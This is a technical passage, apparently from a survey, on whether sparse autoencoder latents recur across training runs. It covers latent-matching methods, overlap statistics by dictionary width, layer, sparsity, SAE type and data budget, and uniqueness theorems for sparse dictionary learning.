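Layer 6 does worst, but the settings differ in too many ways to say why. Its SAEs use 552 latents on an average patch, compared with 76 at layer 11 with half width, and its edits pass through more layers before the output. All three settings use vision models, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models.

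### A cheaper check at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every pair is slow. Li therefore computed the same error at the layer where the SAEs operate, comparing the two contributions before any later layer has acted on them. With *c* for the decoder cosine, ρ for the activation similarity and *r* for the ratio of the matched latent's overall strength to the first latent's, this layer error is

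$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

In the table of three activation vectors, the contributions differ by 3, 3 and 0. The layer error is therefore (9 + 9 + 0)/(4 + 0 + 16) = 0.9, so the pair fails even though its decoder cosine is 1.

The formula also shows that a cosine cut-off of 0.7 is loose for this purpose. For a given *c* and ρ, the error is smallest when *r* = *c*ρ, where it equals 1 − (*c*ρ)². Getting the error below 0.25 therefore requires *c*ρ to be above 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach that, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same patches in the same proportions.

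A stricter cut-off does much better. Li fitted one on a separate setting, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. In each of the three settings, it wrongly predicted the output test result for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. At layer 6 it accepted 255 pairs, four of which failed the output test. Using the layer error as the predictor, with the same 0.25 tolerance, gave 23 to 34 wrong predictions. Li added the layer-error rule after seeing the main results, but its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of latents.

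At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the shared computation, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. But the layer error can miss differences that later layers create. One pair at half width had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on images not used to select the pair.

### Substituting one run's latent for another's

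A substitution test subtracts one latent's contribution from the activations, adds its partner's in the same place, and measures how much the output changes. A perfect partner leaves the output unchanged. If the later layers were linear, the change would equal the difference between the effects of removing each latent, so substitution and Li's comparison would agree. In real networks they can give different results, because the effect of an edit depends on what else is in the activations.

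Substitution can also use a group of latents, which is useful if run B has spread one of run A's latents over several. Li tried two such replacements, still scoring them by removal. The first added up to eight of run B's latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that brought the total closest to the original contribution. The second fitted a weighted sum of all of run B's latents. Neither helped much. At half width, 1,795 pairs passed with the first method and 1,852 with the second, compared with 1,790 for the single match. The weighted sum made at most 11 of the weak matches pass in any setting. Most failures in these SAEs are therefore not cases of a latent cleanly divided into parts.

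Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 benchmark that evaluates matching methods, including cosine and optimal-transport matchers, by removal effects and substitution. This is a better way to choose a matcher than picking the one that yields the most agreement.

### Soft matching by optimal transport

Optimal transport drops the requirement that each latent have one partner. Each latent gets a weight, and the weights in each dictionary sum to 1. A transport plan specifies how much weight moves from each latent in dictionary A to each latent in dictionary B. The optimal plan minimizes the sum, over all moves, of the weight moved times the dissimilarity between the two latents. This minimum measures how far apart the dictionaries are. If all weights are equal and the dictionaries have the same width, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing, which the Hungarian algorithm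 can find.

Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its average squared value, which they call its energy, and penalize each unit of weight moved by 2(1 − ρ). Suppose run A has one latent where run B has two with the same direction, one covering 64% of the energy and the other 36%. Their activation similarities to run A's latent are 0.8 and 0.6. One-to-one matching can pair run A's latent with only one of them, while the transport plan sends 64% of its weight to the first and 36% to the second.

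The plan can also describe absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of what a general latent represents. For example, run A might have one latent for animals and another for dogs, while run B's animal latent doesn't fire on dogs and its dog latent represents both the animal and dog features. If dogs account for a quarter of the animal latent's energy in run A, a quarter of that latent's weight goes to run B's dog latent. These fractions come from idealized cases where no other latents take any of the weight.

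Transport plans between real SAEs are asymmetric. In one pair of SAEs, a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its weight to a similar latent in the other run, but that weight made up only 55% of what the other latent received. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it would not show this difference.

Suvorikova and colleagues tested what the measure could detect by keeping the trained SAEs fixed and changing the text. They trained SAEs with 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, and compared them on stories about animals and stories about family. With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of SAEs disagreed more on the family stories. The average gap was about 0.026 on a cost of roughly 1.03, and its confidence interval excluded zero after allowing for variation in both documents and seeds. Decoder cosines can't detect this difference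 because the decoder vectors stay the same when the text changes.

The comparison with other activation-based measures covers only ten pairs from five seeds. The gap was 15 standard errors from zero under energy-weighted transport and 6.9 for the share of latents with a close nearest neighbor, so both measures detected it. It was 1.5 standard errors from zero under transport with equal weights and 1.1 under the Hungarian algorithm. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the measures estimate different quantities, so these numbers can't be used to rank their statistical power. In larger models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with ten seeds each), the confidence intervals for the topic effect included zero.

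More generally, they find that the weakest latents account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Across six combinations of model and width, the weakest latents, which together carry 10% of the energy, account for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. The strongest latents, which together carry half the energy, account for 16% to 29%.

The transport cost also depends on a smoothing setting that spreads weight over more partners. With smoothing, even an SAE compared with itself has a nonzero cost. Costs from papers that use different smoothing are not comparable.

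*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport to compare individual pairs of latents. For each latent, the method takes the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weights them by the latent's value, and collects the network's activation vectors at those tokens. The distance between two latents is the optimal transport distance between their weighted sets of vectors, which measures how far one set must be moved to match the other. Two latents can be close without firing on any of the same tokens if they fire in similar contexts. The paper uses this method to match latents across layers and does not test it across seeds. Two SAEs trained on the same layer would be an easier case because both sets of vectors already lie in the same space.

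### Choosing a test

Someone who uses a latent as a detector, for example to flag texts about a topic, needs it to fire on the same inputs after retraining. The decoder vector doesn't matter for this use, so the right test is activation similarity, measured on the kind of text the detector will process. The same applies when someone interprets a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly.

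A shared label is weak evidence that two latents are interchangeable in an edit. Li named a latent after an object category if that category covered at least half of the latent's activity on annotated photographs, which left more than nine in ten latents unnamed. Among the few pairs where both latents had names, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed the output test and in 29 of the 30 that failed it.

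For deleting a latent, the output test is the right one, with the layer error as a first screen. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the decoder vector whether or not the latent would have fired, so the encoder doesn't matter, and a decoder cosine near 1 is a reasonable first filter before comparing outputs. For questions about the whole dictionary, such as whether one run splits up what another keeps together, transport works better than any pairing, provided the smoothing and the evaluation text stay fixed.

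## How much two runs share, and which training settings change it

Paulo and Belrose released the first version of their study in January 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR in 2026. Their main experiment uses two TopK SAEs trained identically except for their initial weights. Each has 32,768 latents and learned to reconstruct the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160m, which the block adds to the residual stream. Both trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data, in the same order.

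The two dictionaries share 42% of their latents, or about 13,800, under the strict rule described earlier, which tests both encoder and decoder vectors. In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose concluded that close to 60% of what an SAE learns can depend on the seed.

They also trained SAEs on GPT-2, on SmolLM (a small open model) and on Llama 3 8B, using a different text collection for each. They kept the number of latents at roughly the same multiple of the activation dimension, so the larger model had a wider dictionary. The two Llama dictionaries had 131,072 latents each and shared only 30% of them. In general, dictionaries trained on smaller models overlapped more across seeds, and so did narrower dictionaries trained on the same model. The Llama result alone isn't enough to tell whether the model or the width is responsible, because the model, width and training text all changed.

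### Recurrence over nine runs and over 96

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and matched all 36 pairs among the nine runs. For each group size from two to nine, they computed the share of one run's latents that had no match in any other run in the group, averaged over groups and starting runs. That share falls from about 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine.

The second number rules out the simplest picture of what is going on. Suppose every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, independently of the others. The chance of missing all eight other runs would be

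$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 420 latents out of 32,768. The observed 35% is about 11,500 latents. Some latents must therefore recur far more readily than others.

A model with two kinds of latent fits better. If 35% of latents never recur and each of the rest has a 65% chance of a match in any given run, then two runs share 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, and nine runs leave 35% unmatched. This fits both numbers, but the model also predicts that the unmatched share reaches 36% by the fifth run and then barely moves. Paulo and Belrose instead observed a slow decline, which fits a power law plus a constant. The chances of recurring therefore probably vary widely, with many latents recurring rarely rather than never.

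A power law without the constant fits significantly worse, which the paper takes as a sign that some latents would never have a counterpart in another run. Nine runs are too few to show this, because a latent with a 5% chance of appearing in each run would still be missing from all eight other runs 66% of the time.

Some latents reappear much more often than others across the 96 GPT-2 runs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, and 62% count as either stable or run-specific. Almost none would if every latent had exactly the average reappearance probability of 0.75, because a typical latent would then match in about 71 of the 95 other runs, give or take four.

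### Why 42%, 75% and 0.80 can all be right

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m and present it as evidence that high consistency is attainable. This doesn't contradict the 42% figure, because the three studies measured different things on different dictionaries.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160m | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m |
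| Activations | Sixth feedforward block, output | Layer 7, residual stream | Layer 8, residual stream |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Runs | 2, then 9 | 96 | 3 |
| Quantity | Share of latents with encoder and decoder matches | Average share of latents with a decoder match | Average cosine of one-to-one decoder pairs |
| Result | 42% | 75% | 0.80 |

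The last figure is an average cosine rather than a share of latents. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC across three runs, whereas the other two figures come from settings that weren't chosen for agreement between runs.

Another of their results allows a rough conversion. They sorted the matched pairs from two runs by cosine, and 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs (83%) were above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. If this pair of runs has the average score of 0.80, at least about 48% of pairs must be above 0.7, because a smaller share would make the average too low. The 75% from GPT-2 is within this range. The 42% is a little below it, as expected from a rule that also tests the encoder and was applied to a dictionary twice as wide.

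### Width and layer

On Pythia's feedforward output, Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three widths on the residual streams of three models, with less uniform results. Each cell gives the percentage of stable latents, then of run-specific ones, from comparing runs of the same width.

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
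|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9 / 21.9 | 35.6 / 16.1 | 38.7 / 8.8 |
| | 7 | 44.7 / 8.0 | 44.0 / 6.6 | 43.2 / 5.1 |
| | 10 | 48.4 / 3.1 | 47.0 / 3.5 | 43.3 / 4.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 4 | 42.1 / 13.6 | 55.8 / 10.9 | 63.4 / 4.9 |
| | 7 | 51.3 / 6.2 | 56.9 / 9.6 | 31.6 / 46.8 |
| | 10 | 46.1 / 6.4 | 52.7 / 7.7 | 45.6 / 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65.3 / 4.2 | 64.7 / 2.7 | 58.8 / 2.1 |
| | 12 | 56.3 / 1.3 | 54.8 / 1.2 | 48.2 / 2.4 |
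| | 18 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 62.9 / 0.8 | 50.9 / 2.0 |

From the narrowest to the widest dictionary, the stable share falls in seven of the nine rows, though in some only slightly. Both exceptions are at layer 4, where widening the dictionary raises the stable share and cuts the run-specific share by more than half. So wider dictionaries generally agree less at the later layers, but not at the early ones.

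At Pythia's layer 7, the widest dictionary has a run-specific share of 47%, against 10% at half the width. A large group of dead latents would produce such a jump, but these figures alone don't establish that as the cause. Gerasimov and colleagues note only that some Pythia settings depart from the usual trend with depth.

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. For GPT-2 layer 7 with 16,384 latents, the table reports 44.7% stable and 8.0% run-specific latents, but the same authors' comparison of SAE types reports 52.2% and 9.8% for what looks like the same setting. The 7.5-point gap in stable latents is as large as many of the differences between neighbouring cells, and its cause is unclear.

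The share of stable latents can also fall while their number grows. At layer 18 of Gemma, the stable share drops from 68% to 51% when the width quadruples, but the number of stable latents rises from about 11,200 to about 33,400. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale" describes the share. The wide dictionary is still better for a researcher who wants as many reproducible latents as possible, but a latent picked from it at random is less likely to reappear in another run.

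Theory gives no reason to expect agreement between runs to rise or fall steadily with dictionary width. In synthetic data with a known number of true directions, Song and colleagues found lower agreement when the SAE had twice as many latents as directions (a PW-MCC of 0.77) or a tenth as many (0.60) than when the numbers matched. Nobody knows the right width for a real model, or whether it is the same at layer 4 as at layer 18.

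To find out whether a wide dictionary contains the latents of a narrow one, we have to match latents between dictionaries of different widths. The comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents described earlier did this, and the wider dictionary's "make sure" latent had no close counterpart in the narrower one. Comparing two wide dictionaries isn't enough, because they could agree perfectly and still have replaced most of the narrow one's latents.

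Depth affects overlap more consistently than width does. In GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, the run-specific share falls from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. A separate sweep with 21 SAEs at each GPT-2 layer found more stable latents and fewer run-specific ones in deeper layers. In Gemma, the run-specific share falls with depth at all but the greatest width, although the stable share dips in the middle layers. On Pythia's feedforward outputs, Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap in the middle layers and lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. The results agree for the early layers but differ for the end of the network, though they come from different components. The component an SAE is trained on also affects overlap, in a direction that depends on the model. Feedforward SAEs overlap more than residual-stream SAEs on GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not on Pythia.

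### The number of active latents and the type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct the activations at several values of *k* at once.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Run-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
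| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

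Raising *k* in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but lowers agreement between runs. Between *k* = 32 and *k* = 80, explained variance rises from 0.862 to 0.902, while the run-specific share more than doubles. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the explanation that a tighter limit on active latents leaves fewer near-equivalent ways to write the same activation vector, so different seeds are less likely to settle on different ones.

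Song and colleagues expect the trend to reverse at some point, arguing that too small a *k* also lowers agreement because the SAE can't represent concepts consistently. They propose choosing *k* where PW-MCC peaks. The two positions are compatible if the range from 32 to 80 lies above the peak for GPT-2, but the table doesn't show where that peak is.

TopK and BatchTopK show almost the same seed dependence at 64 active latents. They differ only in whether they limit the number of active latents per token or across a whole batch, so Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the hard limit itself is the main source of seed dependence.

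The L1 SAEs are the most reproducible. With about 62 active latents, 81% of their latents are stable, compared with 52% for TopK SAEs with 64. But the L1 SAEs reconstruct worse, with an explained variance of 0.833 compared with 0.892, and the paper describes this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

L1 SAEs keep part of their stability advantage over TopK SAEs when we compare them at roughly equal reconstruction instead of an equal number of active latents. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains 0.856 of the variance, nearly the same as the TopK SAE with 32, at 0.862. Its stable share is 76%, against 62% for TopK, but it uses almost three times as many latents per token. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK at equal reconstruction. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU has 60% stable and 4% run-specific latents, while TopK has 50% and 12%. HierarchicalTopK, at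 an explained variance of 0.876, has a stable share of 72%, compared with 56% for a TopK SAE with slightly better reconstruction. Poor reconstruction therefore does not fully account for higher stability.

### Longer training

Overlap between seeds rises with training. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured it from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main GPT-2 setting, training the same number of SAEs at each token count. The run-specific share fell early and then flattened out, from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% (1,300 of the 16,384 latents) at 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

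The flattening matters because unfinished training might otherwise explain the 42% and the 30%. The GPT-2 evidence suggests that training ten times longer would help a little but still leave a group of latents that almost never recur. But the sweep covers only one type of SAE at one layer and width, and a curve that looks flat when plotted against tokens could still be falling slowly.

Training length also affects how methods rank. Song and colleagues plotted PW-MCC during training for seven types of SAE on Pythia. BatchTopK started below the Gated SAE but later overtook it, and BatchTopK's score was still rising after 250,000 steps.

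Absorption tends to increase when *k* is smaller and when training lasts longer, but seeds agree more in both cases, so Paulo and Belrose conclude that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. The effect of width is more consistent with absorption as a cause, since wider dictionaries tend to have more absorption and, on Pythia, less overlap. A direct test found no absorption in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, but its designers used it mostly on residual-stream SAEs, so it may miss absorption in a feedforward block.

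### Less data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much data an SAE needs by training four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160m and Qwen3-8B. They streamed web text through each frozen model, collected the activations in a buffer, and kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of them each time the buffer refilled, which gave 5, 25, 50 or 500 million training activations. They matched each smaller run to the 500-million run with Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The table shows the percentage of latents that the two runs share.

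| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160m | L1 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

Every row rises with the training budget, but the usual tests of SAE quality either barely change or move inconsistently. One test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts the next token, on a scale where 1 means no degradation. For BatchTopK on Gemma, runs on 5 million activations scored on average only 0.007 below runs on 500 million, and runs on 25 million only 0.002 below. Scores for probes that detect a chosen concept from a single latent also changed little. Scores for written explanations, and for interventions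 such as removing a spurious correlation, rose in some configurations and fell in others. On most benchmarks, an SAE trained on 1% of the data can therefore score close to the full one while sharing about 2% of its latents with it.

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish that strict overlap from a weaker kind of agreement, in which matching by encoder and matching by decoder give a latent the same partner. For Gemma with BatchTopK at 5 million activations, this holds for 67% of latents, although the average decoder cosine of the matched pairs is only 0.454. Such a match is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one L1 pair with an average encoder and decoder cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the small run's latent responds to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner responds to mathematical expressions and code.

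The percentages are hard to interpret partly because the small and large runs probably began from identical weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, such as latent 2782 with latent 2782. If the SAEs had independent random weights, the chance of this would be about one in 16,000 or less for each pair. If the runs did share starting weights, the overlap between independently started runs could be lower still. Shared weights would also help explain the 67%, since a latent's encoder and decoder could both retain a trace of the same starting vector.

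The number of training steps may also have differed between data budgets. Ghosh and colleagues state that they fixed the number of optimization steps across budgets and used each selected activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the small runs took fewer steps, the table mixes the effect of less data with the effect of shorter training. The GPT-2 sweep to 10 billion tokens has the same ambiguity, because more tokens also meant more updates.

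Each smaller run is compared only with the 500-million reference, not with a second run at the same small budget. The 29% result at 50 million could therefore mean that the data were insufficient, or that even two 500-million runs with different seeds would share little more than 29%.

A theorem in the same paper formalises this point by showing that two runs' dictionaries converge as the data grow if the runs minimise the same objective, have enough data for their samples to represent it, and reach its minimum, and if all the best solutions contain the same latents. The last condition is identifiability, and more data can't make it hold. More data also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the minimum. Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to this failure, which they blame on the many local optima of the loss.

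The choice of training activations also affects an SAE's quality. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma at the smallest budget, farthest-point sampling picks vectors that are 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. The resulting SAEs reconstruct worse, but their latents got better explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons. Two laboratories with equal budgets but different selection rules would therefore train on noticeably different distributions, and seed experiments leave out this source of disagreement.

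### Whether TopK or L1 dictionaries agree more

Before 2025, Leask et al. and Braun et al. had found that more than 90% of latents recur between GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were narrower than theirs and used L1 rather than TopK. In their own comparison on GPT-2, standard L1 SAEs and Gated SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

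Song and colleagues report the opposite on Pythia, where TopK and BatchTopK reached the highest PW-MCC of the seven SAE types they trained. The 30% overlap comes from Llama SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose, who report greater stability for L1, state used TopK. Song and colleagues mistakenly cite it as a result for standard SAEs, which would make it support their finding.

The TopK function is discontinuous, since a tiny change in the activation vector can swap the latent in *k*-th place for another. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this makes training harder and leaves runs stuck at more varied solutions. In TopK's favour, Song and colleagues argue that uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries require an exact limit on active latents. In their synthetic test, TopK recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the standard SAE. The SAE in that test had exactly as many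 latents as there were true directions, and *k* equalled the true number of active ones. A real model offers no such match, so the test shows what TopK can do when its settings are right but is weak evidence about how it compares with L1 when they are wrong.

Rarely active latents lowered the L1 SAE's score in the study by Song and colleagues, and this probably explains part of the conflict. The L1 SAEs on GPT-2, which came out well ahead, can't have had many dead latents, because dead latents would count as run-specific, and only 0.3% to 0.6% of the latents (at most about 100 of 16,384) were run-specific.

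The choice of score can also change which type of sparse autoencoder appears to share more latents between runs. In Ghosh and colleagues' Qwen results at 50 million activations, their strict rule with a cut-off of 0.7 gives 30% shared latents for L1 and 18% for BatchTopK. The order reverses at a cut-off of 0.5, with 41% for L1 and 49% for BatchTopK, and the gap widens at 0.3, to 62% and 73%. L1 has more latents that return almost unchanged, but BatchTopK has more that return approximately. An average cosine such as PW-MCC includes approximate matches, which a count at 0.7 leaves out. The reversal doesn't occur on Pythia, where L1 leads at all three cut-offs, and the ranking of types on GPT-2 stayed the same as Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off.

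Sparsity complicates the same comparison. The BatchTopK SAEs in the data study use 80 or 160 active latents per token. At the two weakest L1 penalties, the 16,384-latent L1 SAEs on Gemma use about 900 to 1,400, which is not very sparse for a vector with 2,304 entries. On GPT-2, where the numbers of active latents are similar, the L1 SAEs have a large advantage in close matches but reconstruct worse. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the best PW-MCC for each SAE type, so the types they compare may also differ in sparsity.

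The evidence suggests that more latents recur nearly unchanged across runs with L1 than with TopK. Two independent studies found this on GPT-2, as did three more recent comparisons with a larger reference run. The claim that TopK runs agree more is based on average similarity, one small model and a synthetic test with ideal settings. No one has yet established whether the Pythia ranking would hold if the same SAEs were scored by counting close matches among live latents only.

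## When sparse dictionary learning has a unique solution

Song and colleagues support their case for TopK with a theorem that the best dictionary is unique for data that meet certain conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to training that stops short of the best solution. If a single dictionary is best and training misses it, better optimisation would bring runs together, but if several are equally good, even a perfect optimiser could return a different one each time.

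### Why training can stop in many places

A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the weights, the loss at the point halfway between them is never higher than the average of their losses. Training on a convex loss can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the lowest one.

The SAE loss is not convex, as reordering the latents shows. The two-latent dictionary from the first section reconstructs (5, 4) exactly, and so does the copy with its latents swapped. Averaging their weights gives both latents the encoder vector (0.5, 0.25) and the decoder vector (0.8, 0.4). Each latent then takes the value 3.5, so the reconstruction is (5.6, 2.8), with a squared error of 1.8.

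Local minima that differ only in the order of their latents are harmless, because matching treats them as the same dictionary. The harmful ones are dictionaries that divide up the data differently. Suppose the data contain three features and the dictionary has three latents. One run might end with two latents sharing the most common feature and the third pointing somewhere between the other two features. Moving one of the first two latents to a neglected feature would eventually lower the loss, but the loss would rise first, because the latent would stop reconstructing its old inputs before it became useful on new ones. Gradient descent tends not to make such moves. A latent also learns only from inputs on which it fires, so it may never get a gradient toward the neglected feature. The initialization therefore affects which arrangement a run ends in.

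### How sparsity can determine the dictionary

The earlier example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, all the data lie on three rays, and a dictionary that reconstructs them with one latent per input must contain those three directions. If two can be active at once, the data fill the plane. A dictionary with all three directions rotated by 30 degrees can then also reconstruct every point using two latents at a time, so the data no longer determine the dictionary.

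The spark of a dictionary captures the difference. It is the size of the smallest set of decoder vectors that is linearly dependent, meaning that one vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent. With *D* for the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors, the spark condition at sparsity *k* is

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

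Equivalently, no two different vectors *z* and *z*′ with at most *k* nonzero entries give the same *Dz*. The factor of two appears because *z* − *z*′ can have up to 2*k* nonzero entries. In the plane, a spark of 3 satisfies the condition for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2.

In *d* dimensions any *d* + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most *d* + 1 and the condition requires *k* to be at most *d*/2. A TopK SAE with *k* = 64 on GPT-2's 768 dimensions is well within that limit. The densest L1 SAEs on Gemma exceed it, because 1,400 active latents would require 2,800 linearly independent vectors in 2,304 dimensions.

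The uniqueness result comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, and Song and colleagues adapt it to SAEs. For a fixed width *F* and sparsity *k*, there is a set of

$$n = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

vectors with at most *k* nonzero entries, called a witness set, with the following property. Suppose a dictionary *D* that meets the spark condition turns these vectors into *n* data points. If another such dictionary *D*′ of the same width reconstructs all the points exactly, again with at most *k* latents each, then

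$$D' = D\,P\,\Lambda,$$

where *P* reorders the columns and Λ rescales them. The latent values also agree, up to the same reordering and the inverse rescaling.

The solution can be unique, for example, when the data are built from three independent directions in three dimensions, with two active at a time. The data then lie on three planes, one for each pair of directions. Any dictionary that fits must reproduce these planes, and each direction is the line where two of them meet.

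The formula for *n* ensures that a rival dictionary must reproduce the same subspaces. There are (*F* choose *k*) sets of active latents, and the witness set has *k* × (*F* choose *k*) points for each. The rival also has only (*F* choose *k*) sets, so at least *k* of the points from each original set must share one of the rival's sets. If those *k* points are linearly independent, they determine the whole subspace.

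For *F* = 16 and *k* = 3 there are 560 possible sets, so *n* is 3 × 560², or 940,800. For *F* = 16,384 and *k* = 64, the GPT-2 setting, *n* is about 10³⁶³, while the longest training run in the previous section used 10¹⁰ tokens.

A witness set is sufficient but may not be necessary. Its sample count covers the worst-case alternative dictionary, but in ordinary data a few points can be enough to identify a subspace. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that some or all of the original directions can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition, its assumed size is too large, or the data contain only a polynomial number of different active sets. A polynomial number grows like a fixed power of *F*, far more slowly than (*F* choose *k*). The sample count alone therefore doesn't rule out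 uniqueness for real SAEs.

### Whether a TopK SAE meets the conditions

Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards meeting all the conditions. TopK enforces exact sparsity by construction, and the loss pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. They derive the spark condition from what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any vector *z* with at most *k* nonzero entries and then encoding the result returns *z*.

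Suppose the round trip works but the spark is 2*k* or less. Then some nonzero vector with at most 2*k* nonzero entries decodes to zero. We can write this vector as *z* − *z*′, where *z* and *z*′ each have at most *k* nonzero entries. Both decode to the same activation vector, but the encoder can return only one code for that activation vector, so the round trip fails for at least one of them.

Training gives the round-trip property under the assumptions that reconstruction error is zero and that every possible *k*-sparse vector is the encoding of some training input. If *z* is the encoding of *h*, decoding *z* returns *h*, and encoding *h* returns *z*.

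No finite dataset can contain an input for every *k*-sparse vector, and Song and colleagues offer diverse training data as an approximation. Whatever the data, a linear encoder can't satisfy the assumption when *k* is 2 or more and the dictionary has more latents than dimensions. Latent *i* can return its own value after a round trip only if the other latents' contributions don't affect it, so $e_i$ must be perpendicular to every other decoder vector. More latents than dimensions can't all meet this requirement, though the two latents in the two-dimensional example do. The proof therefore doesn't show that an ordinary SAE meets the spark condition.

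The spark condition may still hold, since random directions meet it with high probability when *k* is small enough, as Wang and colleagues note. It is hard to verify for a given dictionary, though, because computing the spark is NP-hard and no known method is fast for large dictionaries. A common substitute is to check whether μ(2*k* − 1) < 1, which guarantees the spark condition. Here μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors. For *k* = 64, μ would have to be below 0.008. But μ is at least about 0.035 for any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, so every dictionary of that shape fails this test, even if it meets the spark condition.

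Reconstruction error is a bigger problem. Two decoder vectors with a cosine of 0.98 are linearly independent, and the spark condition measures only linear independence. Replacing one with the other at activation 1 moves the reconstruction by only 0.2. The TopK SAE with 64 active latents on GPT-2 leaves 10.8% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about a third of the activation vector's distance from the mean. Errors that large can easily hide a swap between near-parallel latents, and an exact uniqueness theorem doesn't cover reconstructions with error.

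Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that allows for error. They replace the spark condition with a bound on how much the dictionary distorts lengths:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The bound has to hold only for combinations of latents that fire on some pair of real inputs, so researchers can estimate δ from data. The near-parallel pair above satisfies the bound only with a large δ. For *z* = (1, −1), the squared length shrinks from 2 to 0.04, so δ is at least 0.98. If two SAEs both satisfy the bound and reconstruct almost every input to within ε, their dictionaries and latent values match to within a margin, apart from order and sign. The margin shrinks to zero as ε does, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is small enough to be useful at the reconstruction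 errors of real SAEs.

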